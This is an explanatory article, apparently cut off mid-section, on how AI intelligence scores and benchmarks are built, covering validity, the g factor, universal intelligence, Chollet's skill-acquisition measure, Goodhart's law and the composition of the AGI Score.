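# Measuring general intelligence in AI systems: how composite scores and benchmarks are built, why they saturate and when they mislead

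## What an intelligence score for an AI system claims to measure

An intelligence score for an AI system is a number that expresses how well the system performs across many kinds of mental work, as opposed to one job such as translation or chess. Researchers build these scores from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare AI systems. A benchmark might consist of a few hundred science questions, scored by the percentage of correct answers. A composite score merges several such results into one number, while a cognitive profile reports them side by side. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and answer in text.

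A score can rank AI systems correctly without accurately showing how far apart they are. Even if both the ranking and the distances are right, the score may measure something other than general intelligence. People who argue about AI scores often fail to keep these issues separate.

### From a question to a number

GSM8K is a collection of school mathematics word problems. To score a model on it, an evaluator adds a short instruction to each problem and sends it to the model. A grading program extracts the final number from each reply and compares it with the stored answer. The score is the share of problems on which the two match.

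*Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a practitioner's guide, treats a score as a function of the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring. The choice of tasks also affects the score. The harness is the software, tools and settings through which evaluators run a model on a test. Settings include how long the model may reason before it answers, so one model name can cover several quite different configurations.

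The harness now matters little on simple tests. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with different instructions and settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. The scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Chance can account for this spread, because the standard error at a success rate of 77% on 198 questions is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points. Epoch AI also compared the GPQA scores that developers reported for their own top models with independent reruns, and found no significant differences.

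Scores vary more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools instead of giving one answer. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real faults in open-source programs, changing only the harness moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%, according to Epoch AI. Computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, in which only these resources varied while the model and harness stayed the same. The score rose by 6 percentage points from the tightest setup to the most generous. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes and left the score within noise. Beyond that, the model began to solve tasks it had failed before. On one statistics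 task, some models start by installing a large set of standard software libraries. Under tight limits, the machine runs out of memory before they write any of the solution, whereas a model that codes the mathematics from scratch succeeds. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 percentage points unless the setups match.

A score also depends on how answers are graded. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81% rely at least partly on exact matching, which can mark a right answer as wrong because of its format. The rule for counting attempts can matter even more. A model with an even chance of solving each task on each try would score 50% if it gets one attempt, about 94% if one success in four attempts is enough, and about 6% if all four must succeed.

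### Two inferences

Suppose a system answers 95% of the GSM8K math problems correctly. That figure describes its performance on those problems under a particular test harness, and reading it that way requires no theory of what the problems measure. Concluding that the system is good at mathematical reasoning requires an inference from the test result to an ability, and concluding from this that it is intelligent requires a second inference, from that ability to general intelligence. Every intelligence score for an AI system depends on both inferences.

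Psychologists use the term "construct" for a quality that can't be observed directly, such as mathematical reasoning. Constructs are difficult to infer from right answers because a system can reach the same answers in different ways. It may work through each problem, recognise a familiar template and fill in the numbers, or reproduce a solution from its training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) therefore treats accuracy as an underdetermined proxy for reasoning.

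*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) connects the difficulty to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", a made-up word for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue if first examined later. The two descriptions differ only about emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, "reasons mathematically" and "recognises common word-problem templates" may predict the same answers to every GSM8K item. Another thousand items of the same kind would not distinguish between them, but problems with an unfamiliar structure might.

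A claim of general intelligence goes further beyond the test results than a claim about a narrower ability. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. It is a modest step to conclude that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, since the techniques overlap and anyone can check the claim directly. Concluding that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert is a larger step. Human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and the 15 solutions are weak evidence of those. The broader claim may be true of a given system, but it needs other evidence.

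The wording of AI papers has made this step easier to miss. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) trace how that wording changed. MMLU, a multiple-choice test in subjects from law to chemistry, appeared in 2020 as a measure of knowledge models acquire in training. By 2024, the paper introducing its successor, MMLU-Pro, listed MMLU among benchmarks of "general intelligence", a claim the original paper had not made.

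Separate evidence for each inference also doesn't support the two combined, which is Reynolds's main point. One study might show that GSM8K scores track skill at new word problems, and another that skill at writing proofs correlates with wide general ability. Both skills would be called "mathematical reasoning", but they are different skills, so someone still has to show that they correlate with each other.

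### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have faced the same two steps with human tests for more than a century, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. Reliability is the consistency of a result across repeated measurements. A mathematics test that gives an unchanged system 60% on Monday and 80% on Tuesday has low reliability. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that high reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient, since a test with long-winded problems could very consistently measure reading comprehension instead.

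Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes a problem with the construct validity of bAbI, an older collection of tests. One part of bAbI is supposed to measure basic deduction with puzzles like this one: wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, so what is Emily afraid of? When the researchers grouped about 1,000 puzzles by which models got them right, the groups corresponded to the answer word. One group contained only puzzles with the answer "sheep", and in another the answer was "wolf" for 326 of 329 puzzles. If the models differed only in deduction, the answer word should not affect which models got a puzzle right.

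Researchers distinguish several forms of validity evidence:

- Content validity is the degree to which the tasks cover everything important in the construct. A school mathematics test without geometry falls short.
- Convergent validity is agreement with other tests of the same construct. Two school mathematics tests should rank ten systems in much the same order.
- Discriminant validity is weaker agreement with tests of different constructs. If the mathematics ranking matches a spelling ranking just as closely, the test may not be measuring mathematics in particular.
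- Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts performance on something outside the test, such as how many mistakes the system makes in a shop's accounts.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examined convergent and discriminant validity by comparing the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same capability agreed fairly well, but reasoning tests often agreed with knowledge tests as strongly as with one another. Individual answers showed the same pattern. The researchers predicted held-out answers on pairs of tests, using either a single ability estimate per model or a separate estimate for each test. On an accuracy measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate estimates improved the prediction by only 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, and by 0.016 for two reasoning tests.

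Some tests seemed to measure something other than what their labels claimed. BBQ, a test of social bias, might tell a model that Maria and John go to the gym and then ask which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracks scores on reasoning tests more closely than it tracks scores on other bias tests. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did.

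Even a valid test can stop being useful through saturation, when the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. If ten systems all score between 97% and 99% on 200 problems, the best and worst differ by at most four correct answers. By 2023, RealToxicityPrompts, a test for offensive output, no longer distinguished between versions of GPT. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports that it remained widely used beyond 2024.

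Contamination occurs when a system's training data contains test questions or close variants of them. A model trained on the GSM8K problems and their solutions may simply recall them, in which case its score is poor evidence of mathematical ability. Reusing questions raises this risk, and 38% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reuse material from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

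### IQ and the general factor

The familiar model for an intelligence score is the human IQ. The most widely used IQ test for adults, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, is a battery of short and deliberately varied tasks. The test-taker explains how two words are alike, copies patterns with coloured blocks, repeats strings of digits, and matches symbols to a key against the clock. Before an edition goes on sale, the publisher gives the battery to a sample that mirrors the population. For the 2008 edition this meant 2,200 Americans aged 16 to 90. Their results are the norms, and they turn a raw result into an IQ. In simplified form:

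IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − m) / s

Here x is the person's raw result, m is the average for people of about the same age, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely those people's results spread. The average person gets 100, and someone one standard deviation above the average gets 115. About two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. An IQ is a position in a population, so the same raw result can give a different IQ when the population changes. Later generations who take an old edition of a test almost always average above 100, so publishers collect new norms.

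Adding up scores on such different tasks would make little sense if performance on them were unrelated. The classic evidence that it is related comes from *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, in which the English psychologist Spearman (1904) found that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* recounts how later researchers found the same pattern in many cultures and populations. Spearman explained it by a general factor, or g, the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the correlation among different tests. One prominent AI score is modeled on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchical model of human abilities that places g above broad abilities such as verbal and spatial skill.

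*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that in people, g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests and predicts school results, job performance and income. The g factor also depends little on the choice of tasks. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that when a large sample takes two different batteries, the two resulting g factors correlate highly. A modest battery can therefore stand in for many tests that were never given, which is necessary for inferring general intelligence from particular abilities.

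Psychologists still disagree about what g, the general factor of intelligence, is. It may be a real property of minds that raises performance across mental tasks, or a summary of correlations that arise in some other way. Forecasts based on g hold either way. Because g describes differences among people, nobody can calculate it from one person's answers alone.

### Why the inferences may fail for machines

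Sühr and colleagues compare giving a language model a human intelligence test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot had died.

Their argument turns on measurement invariance. This is the requirement that test-takers with the same underlying ability have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to:

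P(answer | ability, group) = P(answer | ability)

Equal scores in two groups need not mean equal ability unless the test has measurement invariance, meaning that it measures ability in the same way in both groups. Contamination is one thing that can break this invariance. If a person and a model have equal mathematical ability but only the model has already seen the questions, the model will score higher because it has seen them.

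Human exams also leave out whatever their designers can take for granted. AIME, an American school mathematics competition that AI researchers reuse as a benchmark, bars calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. An examiner can reasonably assume that a student who solves them could also multiply larger numbers, given time, but cannot assume the same of a machine. Large numbers were a known weakness of language models when Bean and colleagues wrote, and a high AIME score would not have revealed it.

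A machine can produce a typical human score in a way that psychologists did not anticipate, for example on a personality questionnaire. Human averages lie near the middle of the usual five-point scale, and the scoring reverses some of the items. A model that picks the same option every time can therefore appear to have an average, balanced personality. Sühr and colleagues report this pattern in models trained to follow instructions.

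AI systems also have no obvious population from which to calculate norms. The 53 models that Desai and colleagues tested belong to 31 families, and models from the same family tend to score alike. An average over all models would therefore depend on how many versions each company released.

Machines may still have a general ability. Sühr and colleagues object to applying the human interpretation to machines without testing it, and researchers can test it. Some of the evidence resembles the evidence from humans. Reasoning and knowledge rankings agree closely, which looks like a failure of discriminant validity if the aim is to measure reasoning separately, but a general factor would produce the same agreement. That agreement would also arise if developers with larger budgets trained their models harder on everything. Statistical analyses of whether AI systems have one general ability therefore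 need more than a table of positive correlations.

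## Theoretical arguments about whether general intelligence can be measured

Statistical analysis can show how the scores of existing systems vary together, but not which tasks should count toward general intelligence or how much weight each should get. Some researchers have tried to settle these questions by defining general intelligence, while others doubt that a fixed set of tasks could represent something so open-ended.

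### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) set out to define intelligence for any system, whether a person, a fly or a chess program. They condensed many expert definitions into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a formula.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. After each action the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The reward plays the part that food plays in animal experiments, where the experimenter cannot explain the goal to the rat. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

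Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. It never exceeds 1.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within that limit.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long irregular string usually has no short program.
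- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

The weights have to be unequal because E is infinite. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data should be preferred. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that prefers simple explanations will do well on average when simple environments carry most of the weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

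The formula puts simple agents in a plausible order. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it succeeds only at chess, an environment that takes many bits to describe. A crude learner that keeps a table of its actions and the rewards that followed scores higher, since almost every environment has some regularity that such a table can capture. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations and picks the action with the highest expected reward, gets the maximum score. Legg and Hutter thought some learning algorithms might score higher than people, because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

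Υ cannot be computed. Finding the shortest program for an environment would require running every shorter candidate to see what it produces, but some candidates run forever, and no general method can identify those in advance. Legg and Hutter accept this and call their formula a definition rather than a test. They compare it to the definition of randomness. Statisticians test a sequence for many patterns, but a sequence that passes may still contain a pattern they did not look for, so randomness should not be defined as passing those tests. A practical test of intelligence could similarly sample environments to estimate Υ. Legg and Veness (2011) attempted this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and describe the task as far from straightforward.

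### The reference machine

The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the programming language. In the theory, the language is a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A translator of fixed length can convert programs from one machine to another, so switching machines changes every K by at most a constant number of bits. Even a few bits can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A earns 0.9 in a maze and 0.1 in a card game, while agent B earns the reverse. On one machine the maze takes 3 bits and the card game 5, which gives them weights of 1/8 and 1/32. Over these two environments alone, A scores 0.116 and B scores 0.041. On a machine where the two lengths are swapped, B wins by the same margin.

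Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple reference machines. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the effect can be large. It describes an environment in which the first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", with none. It then constructs a reference machine on which this environment is so easy to describe that it receives 99.9% of the weight. Every agent now scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. Even AIXI, the supposedly perfect agent, scores below 0.001 if its first action leads to hell. By a related construction, any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

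Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a contrived machine is unnatural, but there is no accepted criterion for a natural one. A 2010 attempt to define one by how easily machines simulate each other failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine would still leave the standard machine to be chosen. The contrived machine would probably meet that requirement anyway, since it needs only about ten extra bits to run any program written for an ordinary machine.

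An agent that beats another in every environment also ranks higher under every weighting, so these arguments don't make rankings of real systems arbitrary. But when each agent is better in some environments, a person has to choose the weights, because the mathematics doesn't determine them.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) makes that choice openly. He rejects a single absolute scale for all possible minds and proposes human tasks as the frame of reference, which many later AI scores also use. He argues partly from the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that any two problem-solving methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem is weighted equally. Every successful method, including the human mind, therefore suits some problems better than others. For example, people are good at finding a short route through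 a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always heads for the farthest remaining point.

Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so a battery of athletic tests would yield a general factor. But even the fittest athlete could not survive on Venus, so a general factor can be real and still cover only a limited range.

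Chollet's main argument is that a machine can become skilled at a task without the general ability a person would need to learn it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability that would serve for many other things. A machine can instead get its skill from programmers who write their own knowledge into it, as they did with Deep Blue, or from enormous amounts of practice. Chollet describes a program that stores each training situation along with a good action, and in a new situation looks up the most similar entry. With unlimited training data, this program could master any video game. More data makes it more skilful but doesn't improve its ability to generalise, which depends on its rule for judging similarity.

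OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years of simulated play, in a restricted version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. But when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions within days found reliable ways to win.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. For one task and one course of training, the core of his formula is

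efficiency = generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

All three quantities are measured against the shortest program that solves the task to a chosen standard. Priors are the share of that program's information present in the system at the start. Experience is the relevant new information that training makes available, added up step by step, so a system that needs the same lesson many times accumulates more experience. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the starting system nor the simplest program that solves the training examples perfectly provides. The full formula averages this ratio over possible courses of training and over tasks, and weights each task by its value to whoever sets the test.

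Suppose two systems reach the same standard on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.4 and the other 0.9. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives efficiencies of 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the first and 0.5/1.0 = 0.5 for the second, although both would get the same score on a skill test.

The definition relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so it has the same practical defect as universal intelligence. Nobody can say what fraction of a solution a language model had already absorbed from its training text. Chollet tries to control priors and experience through the design of the tasks. His ARC puzzles use coloured grids and assume only the basic notions of objects, goals, small numbers and geometry that developmental psychologists think infants start with. Each puzzle follows its own rule, so memorised solutions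 should be of little use.

This remedy has drawbacks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. The percentage of puzzles solved also still measures skill, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. That comparison is based on cost and performance, which are easier to observe than the information in Chollet's formula but don't measure the same thing.

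High skill at a task proves only that the system can do that task, and Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure for someone who only wants the task done. Skill is stronger evidence of general ability when the developers could not have foreseen the problem and no close variant appeared in training, because stored answers then explain less of the success. Chollet also likened the deep learning systems of 2019 to his lookup table. That was an empirical claim about those systems, and his argument about skill does not depend on whether it is true of later ones.

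### Finite benchmarks and open-ended ability

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares benchmarks that claim to measure general abilities to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street storybook. The museum claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but when Grover visits, its last door, marked "Everything Else", opens onto the street. The paper sets general intelligence aside and considers narrower claims, such as those about general language understanding. If a finite benchmark cannot support these narrower claims, it can hardly support a claim to measure general intelligence.

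One of Raji and colleagues' cases is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a 2018 collection of English-language tasks. Its designers gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them partly by licensing, file format and whether models still had room to improve. Of the tasks they kept, two involve single sentences, two similarity or paraphrase, and four inference. Raji and colleagues object that no theory of language guided the selection, and that it left out pragmatics, the study of how context shapes meaning. Microsoft nevertheless called it a milestone toward general AI when one of its models passed the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021.

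A larger dataset may still leave out much of what it is meant to represent. ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs, was far larger than its predecessors, but 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues conclude that enlarging a benchmark will not make it a measure of general ability. They recommend reserving benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and studying broader abilities by other means, such as error analysis and tests designed to expose particular weaknesses.

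However, the finite number of tasks in a benchmark is a weak objection by itself. Pollsters can learn about millions of voters from a thousand of them because they select people at random, and evaluators can do the same with tasks. If an evaluator draws n tasks at random from a defined population and scores a system between 0 and 1 on each, the standard error of the average is at most 0.5/√n. For 100 tasks that is 0.05, even if the population is infinite. The stronger objection is that GLUE and ImageNet are convenience samples, not random samples from any population of language or vision tasks, and no formula gives the error of a convenience sample.

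The inference works when someone can specify the population. Reynolds gives a hypothetical example of a law firm that tests an AI research assistant on 200 of its past requests about termination clauses and 200 about notice periods. Lawyers review every memo the assistant drafts. Only one of the termination memos still has a serious defect after review, so the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2.35%. Eighteen of the notice memos have defects, so the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate for those memos is above 5.9%. Both kinds of request fall under employment law, so the first sample supports a conclusion about termination clauses but would have misled anyone who extended it to employment law as a whole.

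No such file of past requests exists for general intelligence, so an evaluator must either choose a population of tasks and defend the choice or show that results on the sampled tasks predict results on other tasks.

### Measuring generality instead

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would choose the population and stop talking about intelligence. They separate three assumptions behind intelligence scores. Generality is the aim that a system should do well on many tasks. Stability is the belief that some fixed set of tasks will go on representing what matters, and realism the belief that an inner quality called intelligence explains the results. Dhar and colleagues keep only generality, which they define as

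generality of model M = average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

where f(M, t) is the model's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution over tasks. An engineer can build a robot that plays handball, badminton and polo, they argue, without believing in athletic intelligence.

An average can hide where a system fails, so a second measure describes how the system's successes are spread across difficulty levels. A small spread means that the system succeeds up to some level and then fails, which makes it predictable. The proposed measure of generality is 1 divided by this spread. On its own, this number is misleading, because a more capable system can score lower. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder gets about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 gets about 0.11. The number makes sense for comparing systems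 with the same total success. A system that solves half of the tasks at each level up to difficulty 2 has the same total success as the first system, but its successes are more spread out, so it gets about 1.7.

The proposal also needs many tasks, not just many questions. Suppose an evaluator gives a model ten benchmarks of 1,000 questions each, and its true scores on different benchmarks vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. Sampling the questions adds an error of at most 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005. Sampling the benchmarks adds 0.2/√10, or about 0.063, and extra questions on the same ten benchmarks will not reduce it. When performance varies between tasks, Dhar and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in concluding that the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the total number of questions. An intermediate step in their proof contains a separate term that shrinks only as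 the number of tasks grows.

Replacing intelligence with generality removes a disputed word, but someone still has to choose Q, over which performance is averaged, just as Legg and Hutter had to choose a reference machine and Chollet had to assign values to tasks. Giving up realism also removes a possible basis for forecasting. A general factor, if one exists in AI systems, would justify forecasts about tasks outside the sample, whereas an average over Q does not. Dhar and colleagues reply that overlapping demands among tasks could produce the same correlations without any inner quality. Such forecasts have to be tested against data to find out how far they hold.

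### Why separate results do not add up

Reynolds argues that a developer who studies each ability separately cannot automatically combine the results into a general claim, even if each result is sound. One of his legal examples shows that this problem can arise when two studies cover the same systems and the same documents. In the first study, systems with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts. In the second, lawyers catch 90% of the defects.

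Suppose the high-scoring system produces 10 defective drafts in 100 and the low-scoring one produces 40. If we combine the studies by applying the reported 90% catch rate to both systems, we expect 1 and 4 defective drafts, respectively, to survive review. But suppose the high-scoring system mostly leaves out relevant cases, and the lawyers catch only 5 of its 10 defective drafts because omissions are hard to notice. The low-scoring system invents citations, and the lawyers catch all 40. The overall catch rate is still 90% (45 out of 50), but 5 defective drafts survive from the high-scoring system and none from the low-scoring one. Combining the studies therefore ranks the systems in the wrong order, even though both studies are accurate.

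Covering more subjects does not remove the "grue" problem either. Success in law, mathematics, coding and spatial puzzles may only mean that the system does well on short, self-contained problems in a familiar format. Reynolds still leaves room for broad conclusions. The evidence can extend step by step if each study samples the cases that the previous one made claims about, and someone tests the assumptions connecting each study to the next.

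### Goodhart's law

The argument so far assumes that nobody is trying to do well on the tests. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A simple model shows how much weight to give a high score when the test has become a target.

Let a system's score be the sum of its general ability and its test-specific skill, meaning whatever raises its result on this test and nowhere else. Across systems, suppose both are normally distributed with mean 0 and independent of each other, ability with variance 1 and test-specific skill with variance v. A system with score s and ability a must have test-specific skill s − a. The probability density of that combination is proportional to

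exp(−a²/2) × exp(−(s − a)²/(2v))

To find the most likely ability, set the derivative of the exponent with respect to a equal to zero. This gives −a + (s − a)/v = 0, and so a = s/(1 + v). The exponent is quadratic in a, which means that ability at a given score is also normally distributed, and its most likely value is its average:

expected ability at score s = s / (1 + v)

If a system scores 2 on a test where the average is 0, its expected ability is 2/1.25 = 1.6 when v = 0.25 and 2/2 = 1.0 when v = 1. In the second case, half of the score comes from skill that is useless elsewhere. This can happen without cheating, because high scorers tend to be high in both components, so picking systems by score also picks those that the test happens to suit. When developers train for the test to different degrees, v grows and expected ability falls further below the score.

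As long as all systems share the same v, a higher score still means a higher expected ability after the discount, so the order of the scores remains the best guess at the order of abilities. The discount does shrink the gaps, so that a 1-point lead in score becomes an expected lead in ability of 0.8 when v = 0.25 and 0.5 when v = 1. The ranking can also be wrong about a particular pair. If one system scores 2 and another scores 1, the chance that the lower scorer is more able is about 10% for v = 0.25 and 31% for v = 1.

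Ranking errors become more systematic when v differs between groups of systems. A score of 2 from a group with v = 1 implies an expected ability of 1.0, while a score of 1.5 from a group with v = 0.25 implies 1.2, so the system with the lower score has the higher expected ability. These results also depend on assuming normal distributions. If test-specific skill occasionally takes extreme values and ability does not, an extremely high score is more likely to reflect test-specific skill than ability, and expected ability can fall as scores rise.

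If training for the test adds the same amount to every system's score, their ranking does not change. But a comparison with last year's scores would appear to show progress even if ability had not changed.

Averaging several tests can give a better estimate of ability. If n tests have independent test-specific components, each with variance v, the variance of their average is v/n. Four tests with v = 1 are then as informative as one test with v = 0.25, and an average score of 2 implies an expected ability of 1.6, compared with 1.0 for a score of 2 on just one of them. The improvement is smaller if the components aren't independent. For example, scores on four multiple-choice tests may all depend partly on the same skill at answering multiple-choice questions, and averaging them doesn't remove the effect of that skill.

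## How multi-category intelligence scores are built and what averaging does to them

Anyone who combines results from several mental abilities into one score has to decide which abilities to include, what counts as success in each, and how much each contributes to the total. Most such scores aim to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with the full range of human mental abilities. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. They also describe *Levels of AGI* (2023), an earlier scheme from their own company, Google DeepMind, that set out stages on the way to AGI and judged systems by how capable and how general they are. It did not specify how to measure the distance between a system and a person. In October 2025, a large group of researchers proposed expressing that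 distance as a percentage.

### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its categories from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which is based on a century of statistical work on human test results and has shaped almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory, is a co-author. The AGI Score is the sum of the scores for ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points.

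| Ability | Subtests and maximum points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
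| Working memory | text 2, sound 2, images and video 4, combinations of these 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | associations 4, meaning 3, exact wording or layout 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | fluency 6, avoiding invented answers 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, music 1 | 0 | 6 |
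| Speed | ten tests, 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues graded both models themselves. Parts of their paper give GPT-5 a total of 58% because a summary table lists 5 points for working memory, but the detailed results add up to 4, which makes the total 57%. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models, although the leading models tracked by Epoch AI include seven released between October 2025 and June 2026. The scores therefore describe AI only as it stood in the summer of 2025.

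*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten categories to a list of 16 broad human abilities that McGrew compiled. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six, most of them physical or sensory, such as smell and touch. From the remaining ten, the AGI Score splits the storage and retrieval of long-term memories into two categories and combines processing speed and reaction speed into one. Merging storage and retrieval again would give GPT-5 a score of 61% on the same results, and also separating the two kinds of speed would bring it back to 58%. Where these boundaries lie barely affects the average, but it heavily affects some other ways of combining the results.

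### Pass marks

Most subtests award points for reaching a pass mark. The 2 points for science depend on American Advanced Placement exams, which secondary school students take for university credit. A model gets 1 point for a top grade in physics, chemistry or biology, and the other for a top grade in a second subject.

The induction subtest uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker picks the piece that completes a pattern of shapes. One version presents the patterns as pictures and another describes them in words. On each version, a model gets no points below the 50th human percentile, 1 point from the 50th, and 2 points from the 90th, so models at the 51st and 89th percentiles get the same score.

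The tests of long-term memory storage take place in a new session, so the model cannot look back at what it has read. For example, a model reads a 3,000-word story, takes in 48 hours' worth of other material, and then answers questions about the plot. After the same delay, it might have to recall at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words, with at least 90% of the words it gives being correct.

A zero on a subtest means only that the model missed the pass mark. To earn the 4 points for avoiding invented answers, a model must invent answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If a new version cut its rate from 40% to 6%, users would notice a large improvement, but the AGI Score would not change. For visual reasoning, a model gets 2 points if it scores above 80% on each of five datasets, including one on reading clock faces, and none otherwise. Equal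 increases in the total may therefore reflect unequal gains in ability. Equal scores can also hide differences, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have 4 points for retrieval but may still invent answers at different rates.

The pass marks also correspond to different levels of human performance. A top grade on an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student in about the top fifth of those who take it. On the speed tests, the pass mark is the average for well-educated adults, so about half of them would miss it on any one test. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered every category, not just someone with a college degree. Their paper gives no total for any actual person. If a typical graduate would score 80%, GPT-5's 57% is much closer to human level than it appears.

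### Changing the weights

Expressed as percentages, GPT-5's ten results are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. A weighted average of such results is

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀)

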